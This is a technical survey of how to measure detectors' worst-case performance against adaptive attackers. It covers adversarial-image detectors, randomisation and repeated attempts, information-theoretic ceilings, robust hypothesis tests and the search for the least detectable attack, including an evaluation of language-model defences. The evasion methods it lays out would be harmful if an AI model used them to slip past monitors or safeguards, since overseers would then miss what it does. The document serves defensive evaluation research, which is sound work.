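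An attacker can find the best version of each input by testing against a copy of the detector, if they have one, or by querying the live detector, if it reveals its decisions and the operator doesn't punish failed attempts. A spammer who can do neither can still send all three versions of each message. If the filter only drops the messages it flags, one version of each of messages 1 to 6 will arrive, so the filter stops only 40% of the messages. If the operator blocks the sender after one alarm, the spammer succeeds only by happening to send the undetected version first. The chance of that is one in three for six of the ten messages, so the filter stops 80%.

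Even the per-input worst case assumes that the attacker can't choose the input. If all ten messages would serve the spammer's purpose, the spammer can send message 1 in disguise A every time, and the detection probability is zero. Averaging over inputs makes sense when the attacker has no control over the input, as when a forger has to get one particular document accepted.

### Attacks that work and attacks that go unnoticed

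Many detectors guard another system, and an attacker has to defeat both. A manipulated image, for example, has to fool a classifier without setting off the detector that screens the classifier's inputs. Let S mean that the attack works on the guarded system. Testers can report the detection probability among attacks that work, P(alarm | S), or the joint success rate, which is the probability that an attack works and raises no alarm:

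**P(S and no alarm) = P(S) × [1 − P(alarm | S)]**

Detection probability among working attacks and joint success rate can rank attacks differently. Suppose attack X always works and raises an alarm 90% of the time, while attack Y works 5% of the time and never raises an alarm. Y has the lower detection probability (0% against 90%), but X has the higher joint success rate (10% against 5%). Joint success rate is the right measure for an attacker who has one attempt and can't check in advance whether it will work. An attacker with a copy of the guarded system can test versions of Y on it and launch only those that work, so detection probability among working attacks matters more for them.

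*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) reports the "attack success rate at N", or SR@N. This is the share of attacks that fool the classifier into giving the label the attacker wanted and aren't flagged by the detector, when the detector's false-positive rate is N%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every attack fooled the classifier and the detector flagged 6%, or that 94% fooled the classifier and the detector flagged none. One minus SR@N is therefore not a detection probability, because it also includes unflagged attacks that failed to fool the classifier.

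They attacked four published detectors with full access to both classifier and detector. This table gives their results for changes of at most 0.01 to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the better of two search methods where they tried both:

| Detector | Attack success in the original evaluation | SR@5 | SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
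| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis (simplified version) | 3% | 99% | 54% |

An alarm that goes off at random half the time would limit joint success to at most 50%. Three of the four detectors did worse at the same false-positive rate. Joint success against Dense Layer Analysis was 44%, but this doesn't establish that the detector did better than a random alarm, because some attacks may have failed to produce the wanted label.

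These figures are closer to the worst single attack than to the per-input worst case. Against Dense Layer Analysis, the two search methods had an SR@50 of 16% and 44%. At least one of them succeeded on between 44% and 60% of the images, depending on how much their successes overlapped. Bryniarski and colleagues picked the target label at random from the incorrect ones, so each figure is an average over labels. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could choose the easiest one for each image and succeed more often.

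### MEAD

In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) applied the per-input rule to detectors of manipulated images. They attacked each natural image in several ways, all within the same limit on the size of the change, and kept only the versions that the classifier misclassified. They counted an image as detected only if the detector flagged every one of those versions, so each image's score is in effect the lowest score among them.

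The versions differed in the algorithm that produced them and in the quantity it tried to maximise. One option was the classifier's usual training loss. Another was Gini impurity, which measures how undecided the classifier is. Maximising it tends to move an image to the border between classes instead of deep into the wrong one. The other two, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Fisher–Rao distance, measure how far the classifier's output has moved from its original value.

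Granese and colleagues tested five detectors on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The table gives the area under the ROC curve, and the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of images under the all-versions rule:

| Detector | Trained on | MNIST: area | MNIST: FPR | CIFAR-10: area | CIFAR-10: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
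| Natural scene statistics (NSS) | Natural and attacked images | 90.7% | 29.3% | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty (KD-BU) | Natural and attacked images | 51.5% | 93.9% | 53.0% | 95.2% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Natural and attacked images | 85.4% | 41.1% | 64.0% | 81.8% |
| Feature Squeezing | Natural images only | 72.8% | 71.3% | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| MagNet | Natural images only | 93.4% | 29.8% | 64.6% | 69.7% |

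On CIFAR-10, even the best detector had to flag about two thirds of natural images to reach 95% detection. The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the detector, so an adaptive attacker could evade detection more often.

One group of attacks on CIFAR-10 shows how much the rule can matter. It allowed a total change of up to 40, summed over all pixel values (a limit on the L1 norm). These are the false-positive rates needed for 95% detection:

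| Detector | Usual loss | Kullback–Leibler | Gini | Fisher–Rao | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 58.5% | 54.7% | 32.6% | 63.3% | 92.5% |
| Feature Squeezing | 5.0% | 4.8% | 68.1% | 5.0% | 64.9% |

When each attack is considered separately, LID does better against Gini and Feature Squeezing does better against the other three. Under the all-versions rule, Feature Squeezing does better. LID does much worse against all four attacks together than against any one of them, which suggests that it misses different images under different attacks.

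In the Feature Squeezing row, the supposed worst case is better than the result against one of the attacks it includes, which should be impossible. The detector needs a false-positive rate of 68.1% against Gini alone but only 64.9% against all four attacks together. The same thing happens on average over all the L1 limits, where Feature Squeezing has an area of 75.4% and a false-positive rate of 64.8% under the all-versions rule, compared with 73.5% and 67.6% against Gini alone.

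Granese and colleagues trace this to the discarded attacks. At the L1 limit of 40, the attack that used the usual loss fooled the classifier on 95% of images, and the Gini attack on 70%. The two results therefore have different denominators. To see the effect, take 100 images with these success rates, and suppose that the 70 are among the 95. Suppose also that the detector catches half of the successful Gini versions and all of the others:

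| Attacks | Images with a working attack | Images where the detector catches every working version | Detection rate | Joint success, out of 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini alone | 70 | 35 | 50% | 35% |
| Usual loss alone | 95 | 95 | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 95 | 60 | 63% | 35% |

The second attack adds 25 images on which Gini had failed. The detector catches all of them, so its detection rate rises from 50% to 63%, although the attacker has lost nothing. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring joint success as the share of all starting images that have at least one version that works and goes unflagged. An extra attack can't lower that share.

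The inequality between the worst single attack and the per-input worst case holds only when both are computed on the same inputs. MEAD's formula for a detected image, read literally, requires every attack to fool the classifier, but the accompanying text counts only the attacks that succeed.

The minimum also depends on the number of attacks. MEAD's L1 groups contain four versions of each image, while its L∞ groups on CIFAR-10 contain 12 or 13. More versions give the detector more chances to miss one, so differences between the groups partly reflect how many attacks the testers tried. Sampling error can also lower a measured minimum as the list of attacks grows.

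### The minimax follow-up

MEAD measured the problem but did not propose a better detector. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) combines four small detectors, each trained on attacks that maximise one of the four quantities. For each image, every detector gives a probability that the image is an attack, and the method takes a weighted average, with weights that minimise the largest extra loss compared with any one detector. In practice, only the highest and lowest probabilities affect the result. If they are 90% and 10%, the combined probability is 50%, regardless of the other two.

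This is a minimax rule, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum detection probability. The calculation treats each detector's output as the truth about one kind of attack, so its guarantee is only relative to the four detectors. If all four miss an attack, their average will miss it too.

The combined detector did much better than NSS in most of the MEAD groups. The largest gain was in a CIFAR-10 group of 13 attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.125, where the area under the curve was 88.9% for the combined detector and 9.4% for NSS. NSS had an area of at least 99.3% on 12 of these attacks and 9.4% on the other, a random search called Square Attack. Its average over the 13 attacks is about 93%, but its per-input worst case is 9.4%, the same as its result on Square Attack alone. NSS did better than the combined detector in some groups, including one with small rotations and shifts,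 where its area was 88.5% compared with 82.7% for the combined detector.

The follow-up also tested attackers who targeted the four detectors as well as the classifier. With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel value, the combined detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 95.9% to 36.5%, so it usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than natural ones. The false-positive rate needed for 95% detection rose from 8.8% to 96.4%. Training the four detectors on these attacks raised the combined area to 54.6%, compared with 36.2% for the best single detector. Combining them helped, but the result was only slightly better than chance. The combined detector's high figures on the original MEAD attacks therefore did not predict its performance against an adaptive attacker well.

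### Randomised detectors

Some detectors make a random choice for each input, such as which check to run. The worst case then depends on whether the attacker sees the result of that choice before committing to an attack. Write r for the random draw and D(a, r) for detection of attack a under that draw:

| Attacker | Worst-case detection probability |
|---|---|
| Chooses without seeing r | min over a of [mean over r of D(a, r)] |
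| Chooses after seeing r | mean over r of [min over a of D(a, r)] |

The same inequality as before applies, so seeing the draw can only help the attacker. Suppose one check catches only attack A, another catches only attack B, and the operator can run only one per input. If the operator always runs the same check, an attacker who knows which one it is will use the attack it misses and never raise an alarm. If the operator chooses by tossing a coin for each input, either attack raises an alarm half the time. But if the attacker sees the result of the toss before choosing an attack, the detection probability is zero again.

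Carlini and colleagues ask designers to state what the attacker knows about the randomness. They also suggest testing the evaluation by fixing the random draw, since an attack that fails even with a fixed draw is probably faulty. Having a very large number of possible draws may not help the detector much, because an input that evades it under a moderate number of draws will often evade it under new ones.

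Experiments on randomisation have had mixed results. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, randomised both the training and the use of a random-forest classifier, and found that it became harder to evade on intrusion-detection and spam data. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated attackers who prepare by probing a randomised defender. An attacker who trusted each answer was easily misled, but sending every probe several times and discarding those with inconsistent answers raised the measured attack rate by 16.7%.

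*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared fresh and fixed randomness in three image classifiers designed to resist attack. The choice made little difference for two of them. The third, DiffPure, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise along with any manipulation. Under a standard attack, DiffPure classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern.

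Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step, but the 21-point difference still needs an explanation. Knowing the noise may help the attacker, in which case fresh noise is useful protection. Or the fresh noise may only have confused that particular attack algorithm, in which case a better attack would remove the advantage.

### Repeated attempts

Randomness in a detector helps attackers who can try again. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a detector catches an attack with probability p and makes a fresh random draw each time, it catches all N attempts with probability pᴺ. At p = 90%, the probability of catching all ten of ten attempts is 35%. A deterministic detector always gives the same result for the same input, so resubmitting that input doesn't help the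 attacker.

Calculating the effect of repeated attempts requires the detection rate for each attack, not just the average. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks overall. If it catches every attack with probability 90%, its chance of stopping all ten of ten attempts is 35%. If it always catches nine attacks out of ten and never catches the tenth, the average chance of stopping every attempt stays at 90% however often attackers repeat an attack. Testers therefore need to run each attack many times to estimate its detection probability p, then average pᴺ over the attacks, where N is the number of attempts. Raising the average rate to the power N instead can make the detector look far weaker than it is.

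Lucas and colleagues did this for a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the results into votes, and calculated how often each image would get the right label. As the number of attempts grew, accuracy with fresh noise fell below accuracy with fixed noise, even with 100 copies in each vote.

They conclude that designers should avoid randomness where possible, but their attacker only resubmits the same input. If the attacker can switch inputs, randomness helps in the two-check example, even with retries. Against a fixed check that catches only A, an attacker whose first attempt fails can try B, which always gets through. The coin toss stops both attempts 25% of the time.

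The Nag Factor also assumes that failed attempts take little effort and carry little risk. If an operator blocks an attacker after k alarms, the attacker has k attempts, and the detector stops them all with probability pᵏ. Blocking after the first alarm removes the benefit of retrying, unless the attacker can open a new account.

In other campaigns the attacker has to go unnoticed many times, like an intruder who copies files every night for ten nights. One alarm may then be enough to start an investigation. If the nights are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and repetition helps the defender:

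| Detection probability per attempt | Catches all ten attempts | Catches at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |

Independence is a strong assumption here. If the intruder does exactly the same thing every night, a deterministic detector that misses the intrusion on the first night will also miss it on the other nine.

The false-positive rate also has to cover the whole campaign. If the rate is 1% per night and nights are independent, an honest user has a 9.6% chance of setting off at least one alarm in ten nights. An evaluation that reports 65% detection over ten nights should therefore report the 9.6% with it, not the nightly 1%.

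## How well any detector can do against a constrained attacker

A low worst-case detection probability can mean that the detector is poor, or that the allowed attacks are so close to ordinary use that every detector would miss most of them. To find out which, evaluators can work out the best result any detector could achieve against the same attacks at the same false-positive rate.

### The total-variation ceiling

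Suppose benign use produces observations with distribution P, and an attack produces them with distribution Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

**TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx**

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same observation.

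An alarm is also an event. If benign use triggers it with probability α and the distance is δ, the attack can trigger it with probability at most α + δ. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) gives this bound in a form that cannot exceed 100%:

**TPR ≤ FPR + min(δ, 1 − FPR)**

A detector can reach this ceiling in some cases. Suppose benign use produces each number from 1 to 100 with probability 1%, while an attack produces each number from 1 to 80 with probability 1% and 101 with probability 20%. The distance is 20%. A detector that flags 101 and one of the numbers from 1 to 80 has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 21% of attacks, the most possible at that rate.

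The same distance determines how low the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate can be. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses the Neyman–Pearson rule to show that the minimum is exactly 1 − δ.

For a whole admissible set, the ceiling depends on the policy that comes closest to benign use:

**worst-case detection probability at α ≤ α + min over π in Π of TV(P, Q_π)**

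The null attack is the extreme case, with a distance of zero and a ceiling of α.

An attack budget does not determine δ. A limit on pixel changes restricts how far each image moves, whereas total variation distance depends on how much the distributions of attacked and benign images overlap. An invisible change to every image could leave a pattern that no benign image contains, which would make the distance 1. Evaluators therefore need to know something about both distributions to use the ceiling.

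### A Gaussian example

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a harmful act shifts that distribution up by 3. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33, and the detector catches about 75% of attacks. If the constraints let the attacker reduce the shift to 2, detection falls to about 37%.

| Shift left after hiding | Total variation distance | Ceiling at an FPR of 1% | Best possible detection at an FPR of 1% |
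|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 88% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 39% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The last column is exact, because a simple threshold is the Neyman–Pearson test for these scores. The ceiling is looser. For a shift of 2, a detector reaches it only with the threshold at 1, which gives a 16% false-positive rate and 84% detection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the ceiling is nearly twice the best achievable detection rate. It therefore rules out a claim of 80% detection but not a claim of 60%, which is also impossible. Evaluators who know both distributions should calculate the exact figure and use the ceiling only when they know just a limit on the distance between them.

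More observations help the defender. According to *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), the distance over N independent observations lies between the distance for one observation and N times that distance. For independent, normally distributed readings, averaging N of them makes a shift √N times as large relative to the standard error. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is almost undetectable in one reading, but over 900 readings it is as easy to detect as a shift of 3 standard deviations in one reading. An attacker must therefore halve the shift to stay equally hidden over four times as many readings.

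The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to use with many observations because it adds up over independent ones. It is the average of ln(q/p) over observations that the attack produces. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If N independent observations each have a KL divergence of κ from benign use, the probability of detection cannot exceed α + √(Nκ/2), where α is the false-positive rate.

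*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that as the distribution of AI text approaches that of human text, δ approaches zero, and so does any detector's advantage over a random alarm. The paper also cites a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples. Both results assume one known distribution of human writing. But students write in many ways, and a teacher who promises every student a false-positive rate of 1% has to meet that rate on a whole set of benign distributions.

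### Least favourable distributions

Minimax testing deals with sets of distributions on both sides. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, survey the theory, which in its simplest form has four steps:

1. Write down an "uncertainty set" of possible benign distributions and another of possible attack distributions.
2. Find the pair, one from each set, that is hardest to tell apart.
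3. Build the Neyman–Pearson test for that pair.
4. Check that no other distribution in the sets gives this test a higher false-positive rate or a lower detection probability.

A pair that passes the last check at every threshold is called least favourable. Write Q₀ and Q₁ for its benign and attack members, and l = q₁/q₀ for their likelihood ratio. For every threshold λ, every benign distribution P₀ and every attack distribution P₁ in the sets, it must satisfy:

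**P₀(l > λ) ≤ Q₀(l > λ) and P₁(l > λ) ≥ Q₁(l > λ)**

The first condition means that no benign use in the set has a higher false-positive rate than Q₀. The second means that the detection probability under Q₁ is the lowest for any attack in the set. No other detector with the same limit on false positives can guarantee a higher detection probability, because none can beat the Neyman–Pearson test even on Q₀ and Q₁ alone.

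In the Gaussian example, if the attacker can choose any shift of 2 or more, a shift of exactly 2 is the hardest to detect, and the guarantee is 37%. In the sensor example, the attacker can push the sensor three units up or down, and neither direction is harder to detect than the other. The least favourable attack chooses the direction by a coin toss. A detector's lower detection probability for the two directions cannot exceed its average over them, and no test averages above 85%, so the two-sided test's 85% is the best possible guarantee.

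If the conditions hold for one observation, they also hold for any number of them. The hardest attack to detect then consists of independent draws from Q₁. Fauß and colleagues note that dependence between observations does not help the attacker, as long as each observation's distribution, given the earlier ones, stays within the set.

Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, reach a similar conclusion for an attacker who watches the detector. Their detector can remember only which of S internal states it is in. Before each observation, the attacker sees all past observations and states, and then picks a distribution from the permitted set. When a least favourable pair exists, this attacker does no better than one who draws from Q₁ every time. The lowest long-run error rate that a detector can guarantee is:

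**1 / (1 + √(γ^(S−1))), where γ = (highest value of q₁/q₀) × (highest value of q₀/q₁)**

For example, suppose a warning light comes on in at most 20% of benign observations and at least 80% of observations under attack. Then γ is 16, and a detector with four states can keep its error rate to 1.5%. If the attacker can reduce the 80% to 60%, γ falls to 6 and the lowest achievable error rate rises to 6.4%.

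### Huber's clipped likelihood ratio

The modern theory began with Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965). He considered two kinds of set around an idealised distribution. One contains every distribution within a fixed total variation distance of it. The other, called ε-contamination, allows a fraction ε of the observations to come from any distribution.

The ordinary likelihood-ratio test multiplies the ratios for all the observations, so an attacker can use one extreme observation to outweigh the rest. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) gives this sensitivity to extreme observations as the reason the classical sequential test is not robust. Suppose benign readings are normal with mean −1 and attack readings are normal with mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of attack to benign for a reading x is then e^(2x). Nine readings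 of 1 give a combined ratio of e^18, which is strong evidence of an attack. But if the attacker can set a tenth reading to −10, it multiplies the ratio by e^(−20), and the total favours benign use by about seven to one.

Huber's test limits how much any one reading can contribute. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) uses these same two normal distributions as an example. With 10% contamination on both sides, the test treats every reading above about 0.7 as 0.7 and every reading below about −0.7 as −0.7, so each reading's likelihood ratio stays between about ¼ and 4. The attacker's tenth reading now cancels only one of the other nine, and the evidence favours an attack by more than 60,000 to one.

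Clipping protects the detector from extreme values, but these are not the attacker's best choice against a clipped test. Fauß and colleagues show that the most damaging outliers fall in the same range as clean data and look as if they came from the other hypothesis. In this example, an attacker gains nothing by faking a reading below −0.7, so the faked value can be quite ordinary.

The guarantee for a single reading is weak. The uncontaminated distributions are two units apart, so detection at a 1% false-positive rate is again 37%. If only the attack readings can be contaminated, the attacker can make 10% of them look benign, and detection falls to about 33%. If the benign readings can be contaminated too, the guarantee falls to 4%, because up to 10% of benign readings might be high and the detector has to ignore most high readings to keep false alarms at 1%. For this detector, poor knowledge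 of ordinary use therefore lowers the guarantee far more than the attacker's freedom to fake one reading in ten. With ten independent readings, the guarantee rises to roughly 90%.

If contamination rises far enough, the two sets overlap and the least favourable distributions become identical. The attacker then has a null attack, and no detector can guarantee to do better than raising alarms at random. With equal contamination on both sides, this happens when ε reaches δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the total variation distance between the two idealised distributions. The threshold is about 41% in the example here, and about 28% in another example from Fauß and colleagues. This breakdown point depends only on the sets, so improving the detector cannot raise it.

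### When no least favourable pair exists

Huber and Strassen showed in 1973 which sets have least favourable pairs. For each event A, let v(A) be the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. Their condition, known as a 2-alternating capacity, requires that for any two events:

**v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)**

Lowering a detector's threshold enlarges the set of observations that trigger an alarm. The condition ensures that one distribution can minimize the detection probability as this set grows, so the attacker doesn't have to change plan when the operator changes the threshold. Contamination and total variation sets satisfy the condition.

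Sets defined by a limit on KL divergence generally have no single pair of distributions that is worst for the detector at every threshold. The attacker uses the least divergence to avoid an alarm by moving probability from just above the threshold to just below it, so the best attack depends on the threshold. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with a Relative Entropy Tolerance* (2007) showed that a minimax test still exists for a single observation if the detector may sometimes decide at random, and *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2015) also derived randomised tests for KL sets. But the solution applies only to one threshold and one observation, and multiplying its likelihood ratios over several observations does not give a minimax test for all of them.

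The randomisation can matter a great deal. Robust tests for these sets may give a large share of observations a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which is no evidence either way. In one example from Fauß and colleagues, the false-positive rate is 12.5% if the detector never raises an alarm on those observations and 50.7% if it always does. To get a rate between the two, an operator has to raise the alarm on some of them at random. Fauß and colleagues regard such heavy dependence on randomisation as a sign that the designer chose uncertainty sets that are too large.

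For sets without a least favourable pair, designers often settle for an asymptotic test, which makes the worst-case error rates fall as fast as possible with more observations. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) traces this approach for KL sets. Until recently, the finite and asymptotic theories were largely separate, and designers found some of the finite tests by guesswork.

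Gül connects them. He proves that whenever a minimax test exists for every finite number of observations, it is also a solution of the asymptotic problem. Designers can therefore solve the asymptotic problem first, by choosing the two distributions that make this measure of overlap as large as possible:

**D_u = ∫ g₁(x)^u g₀(x)^(1−u) dx, with u between 0 and 1**

A finite-sample solution exists only if the same pair maximises the overlap for every u. In Gül's numerical examples, the best pair changed with u for sets that limit the mean and variance of the readings and for sets that limit how often readings fall in a given range, so those sets have only asymptotic tests.

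This matters for harm floors that are averages. The wireless cheater's floor, for instance, limits its average waiting time, and Radosavac and colleagues identified the cheater that is hardest to detect only for small error rates, which require long observation. A worst-case attack calculated this way may not be the worst for a detector that must decide after three or four readings.

Gül also extends Huber's total variation result to uncertainty sets of unequal size. Operators usually have far more data on benign use than on attacks, so a small uncertainty set for benign use and a large one for attacks is often more realistic than two of equal size.

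### Games with a distortion limit

Uncertainty sets describe what the detector might see but not how the attacker produces it. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) models an attacker who alters sequences of n symbols. The attacker can alter sequences from the malicious source to hide them, with total distortion of at most nΔ₁, and benign sequences to cause false alarms, with total distortion of at most nΔ₀. Attackers sometimes alter benign sequences to flood an intrusion detector with alerts. The detector has to keep its false-positive rate below a limit that shrinks exponentially with n, even on altered benign sequences.

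The detector uses only how often each symbol occurs. For long sequences, its best strategy is to find the original sequence closest to benign use, measured by KL divergence, that the attacker could have turned into the observed one. It raises an alarm if that divergence is too large. This strategy does not require knowledge of the malicious source.

The attacker also has a strategy that is best whatever the detector does, which game theorists call dominant. The attacker groups the permitted alterations by how many symbols of each kind they change into each other kind, picks a group with equal probability, and then picks a random alteration from it. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector or the two sources. This works because the number of groups grows only as a power of n, while the error rates shrink exponentially, so picking a group at random instead of the best one doesn't change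 the exponential rate.

The random attack is "best" only in terms of its exponential rate. For a sequence of 1,000 binary symbols, the proof allows its miss rate to be up to about a million times lower than that of the least detectable attack. That factor disappears from the exponential rate as n grows, but it could decide the result of a real test, so the random attack is not a substitute for searching for the least detectable one.

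The condition for reliable detection is more useful. When the distortion measure is a true distance, both error rates can vanish exponentially only if:

**EMD(P₀, P₁) > Δ₀ + Δ₁**

The earth mover's distance (EMD) between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of soil, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance it moves. Suppose 10% of benign symbols and 30% of malicious symbols are ones, and distortion is the fraction of symbols the attacker flips. The EMD is then 20%. An attacker who may flip 15% of the malicious symbols can reduce the ones only to about 15%, so a detector can still tell the difference given a long enough sequence. An attacker who may flip 20% can match the benign frequency, and more data won't help the detector. Only the total of Δ₀ and Δ₁ matters, so flipping 10% on each side has the same effect as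 flipping 20% of the malicious symbols.

The Gaussian example has a similar boundary. An attacker who hides one of the three units in every reading evades a single-reading detector 63% of the time, but a detector that uses ten independent readings almost always catches this attacker. An attacker who can hide all three units is undetectable with any number of readings. A single-reading result therefore doesn't show whether more readings would catch an attacker.

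If distortion is not a true distance, the attacker may be able to do more than the sum of the two limits suggests. For example, with squared error and a limit of 1 on each side, the earth mover's distance must be above 4, instead of 2, before Tondi and colleagues' results guarantee that the sources are distinguishable. The theorems also assume that the source produces each symbol independently and that the detector uses only symbol frequencies. Barni and Tondi's monograph covers other versions of the game, including ones that vary what each side knows about the sources.

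### Tramèr's reduction

Nobody knows the benign distribution of images well enough to calculate any of these limits. Tramèr (2022) offers an indirect check in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A successful detector of manipulated images could be used to build a classifier that resists manipulation, and researchers know a good deal about how hard such classifiers are to build.

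Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The classifier must label every altered version within its distance correctly, with no option to reject. Tramèr builds it from the detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image x̂. If the detector doesn't reject it, use its label.
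2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 succeeds because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other image in range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so if the detector accepts it, its label is correct. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε. An error-correcting code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct for the same reason.

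The second step would take an impractical amount of computing for a neural network, since it has to search every image within range. But the construction needs no additional training data. It also works approximately in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject some unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly.

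Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. For example, one detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This table compares some of the claims, listed by the detectors' designers, with the best robust classifiers that Tramèr could find at half the distance:

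| Detector | Images | Largest change (ε) | Detector's claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
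| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ of 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, all but those of Roth and Jha, the claimed robustness implied a more robust classifier than any then available, yet none of their papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr thinks the claims were more likely wrong, mainly because most of the papers reported tests against fixed attacks only. Other researchers had already broken several of the detectors with stronger attacks. Raghuram and colleagues also used an implausibly large budget, allowing changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

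Tramèr describes all 12 detectors as implying robustness "far beyond the state-of-the-art", which is too strong for some of them. The robustness implied by Yu's detector was only two percentage points above the state of the art, and the figure for Feinman and colleagues' detector was seven. The gaps for Miller's and Raghuram's detectors are large enough to be hard to explain away.

The reduction doesn't prove that any of the detectors fail. It produces no attack, and a classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust than a practical one. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to be limited by data. Existing methods can train classifiers to resist manipulation on all of their CIFAR-10 training images, but the resistance doesn't carry over fully to new images. This evidence is about current methods and could change. The comparison dates from 2022, so anyone using it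 now would have to look up the best current classifiers.

Detection can still be useful, because a detector can cover twice the distance of an equally accurate classifier. The proven guarantees in Tramèr's comparison are consistent with this. The best certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

Finally, the proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for a sticker placed on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not. The reduction also assumes that each benign input has a correct label that the attacker is trying to change. An intrusion detector that looks for stolen files has no such label to recover, so Tramèr's result doesn't limit how well it can work.

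## Searching for the least detectable attack

For most real detectors, nobody can calculate the worst-case detection probability, because there are too many attacks to test one by one. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker can change every value by up to 8 in either direction, one photograph has up to 17^3,072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

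Evaluators therefore run a search algorithm and measure the detection probability of the best attack it finds. Any attack π̂ in the admissible set Π gives an upper bound on the minimum:

**min over π in Π of P(alarm | π) ≤ P(alarm | π̂)**

If a search finds an attack that the detector flags 30% of the time, the worst-case detection probability is at most 30%. A stronger search might lower this bound to 10%, but no later search can raise it, because the first attack still works. A low figure is therefore good evidence that the detector is weak, but a high figure may only reflect a weak search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences for language models and concluded that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

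The bound holds only if the attack belongs to the admissible set and does the required harm. Automated searches often find loopholes in the scoring instead. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the search learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score but provided little information about the defence. They checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### Two conditions at once

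To get past a guarded image classifier, an altered image x′ has to meet three conditions:

- It stays within the budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- The classifier gives it the label t that the attacker wants: f(x′) = t.
- Its detector score stays at or below the threshold: g(x′) ≤ τ.

The evaluator sets τ on benign images before the search starts, which fixes the false-positive rate.

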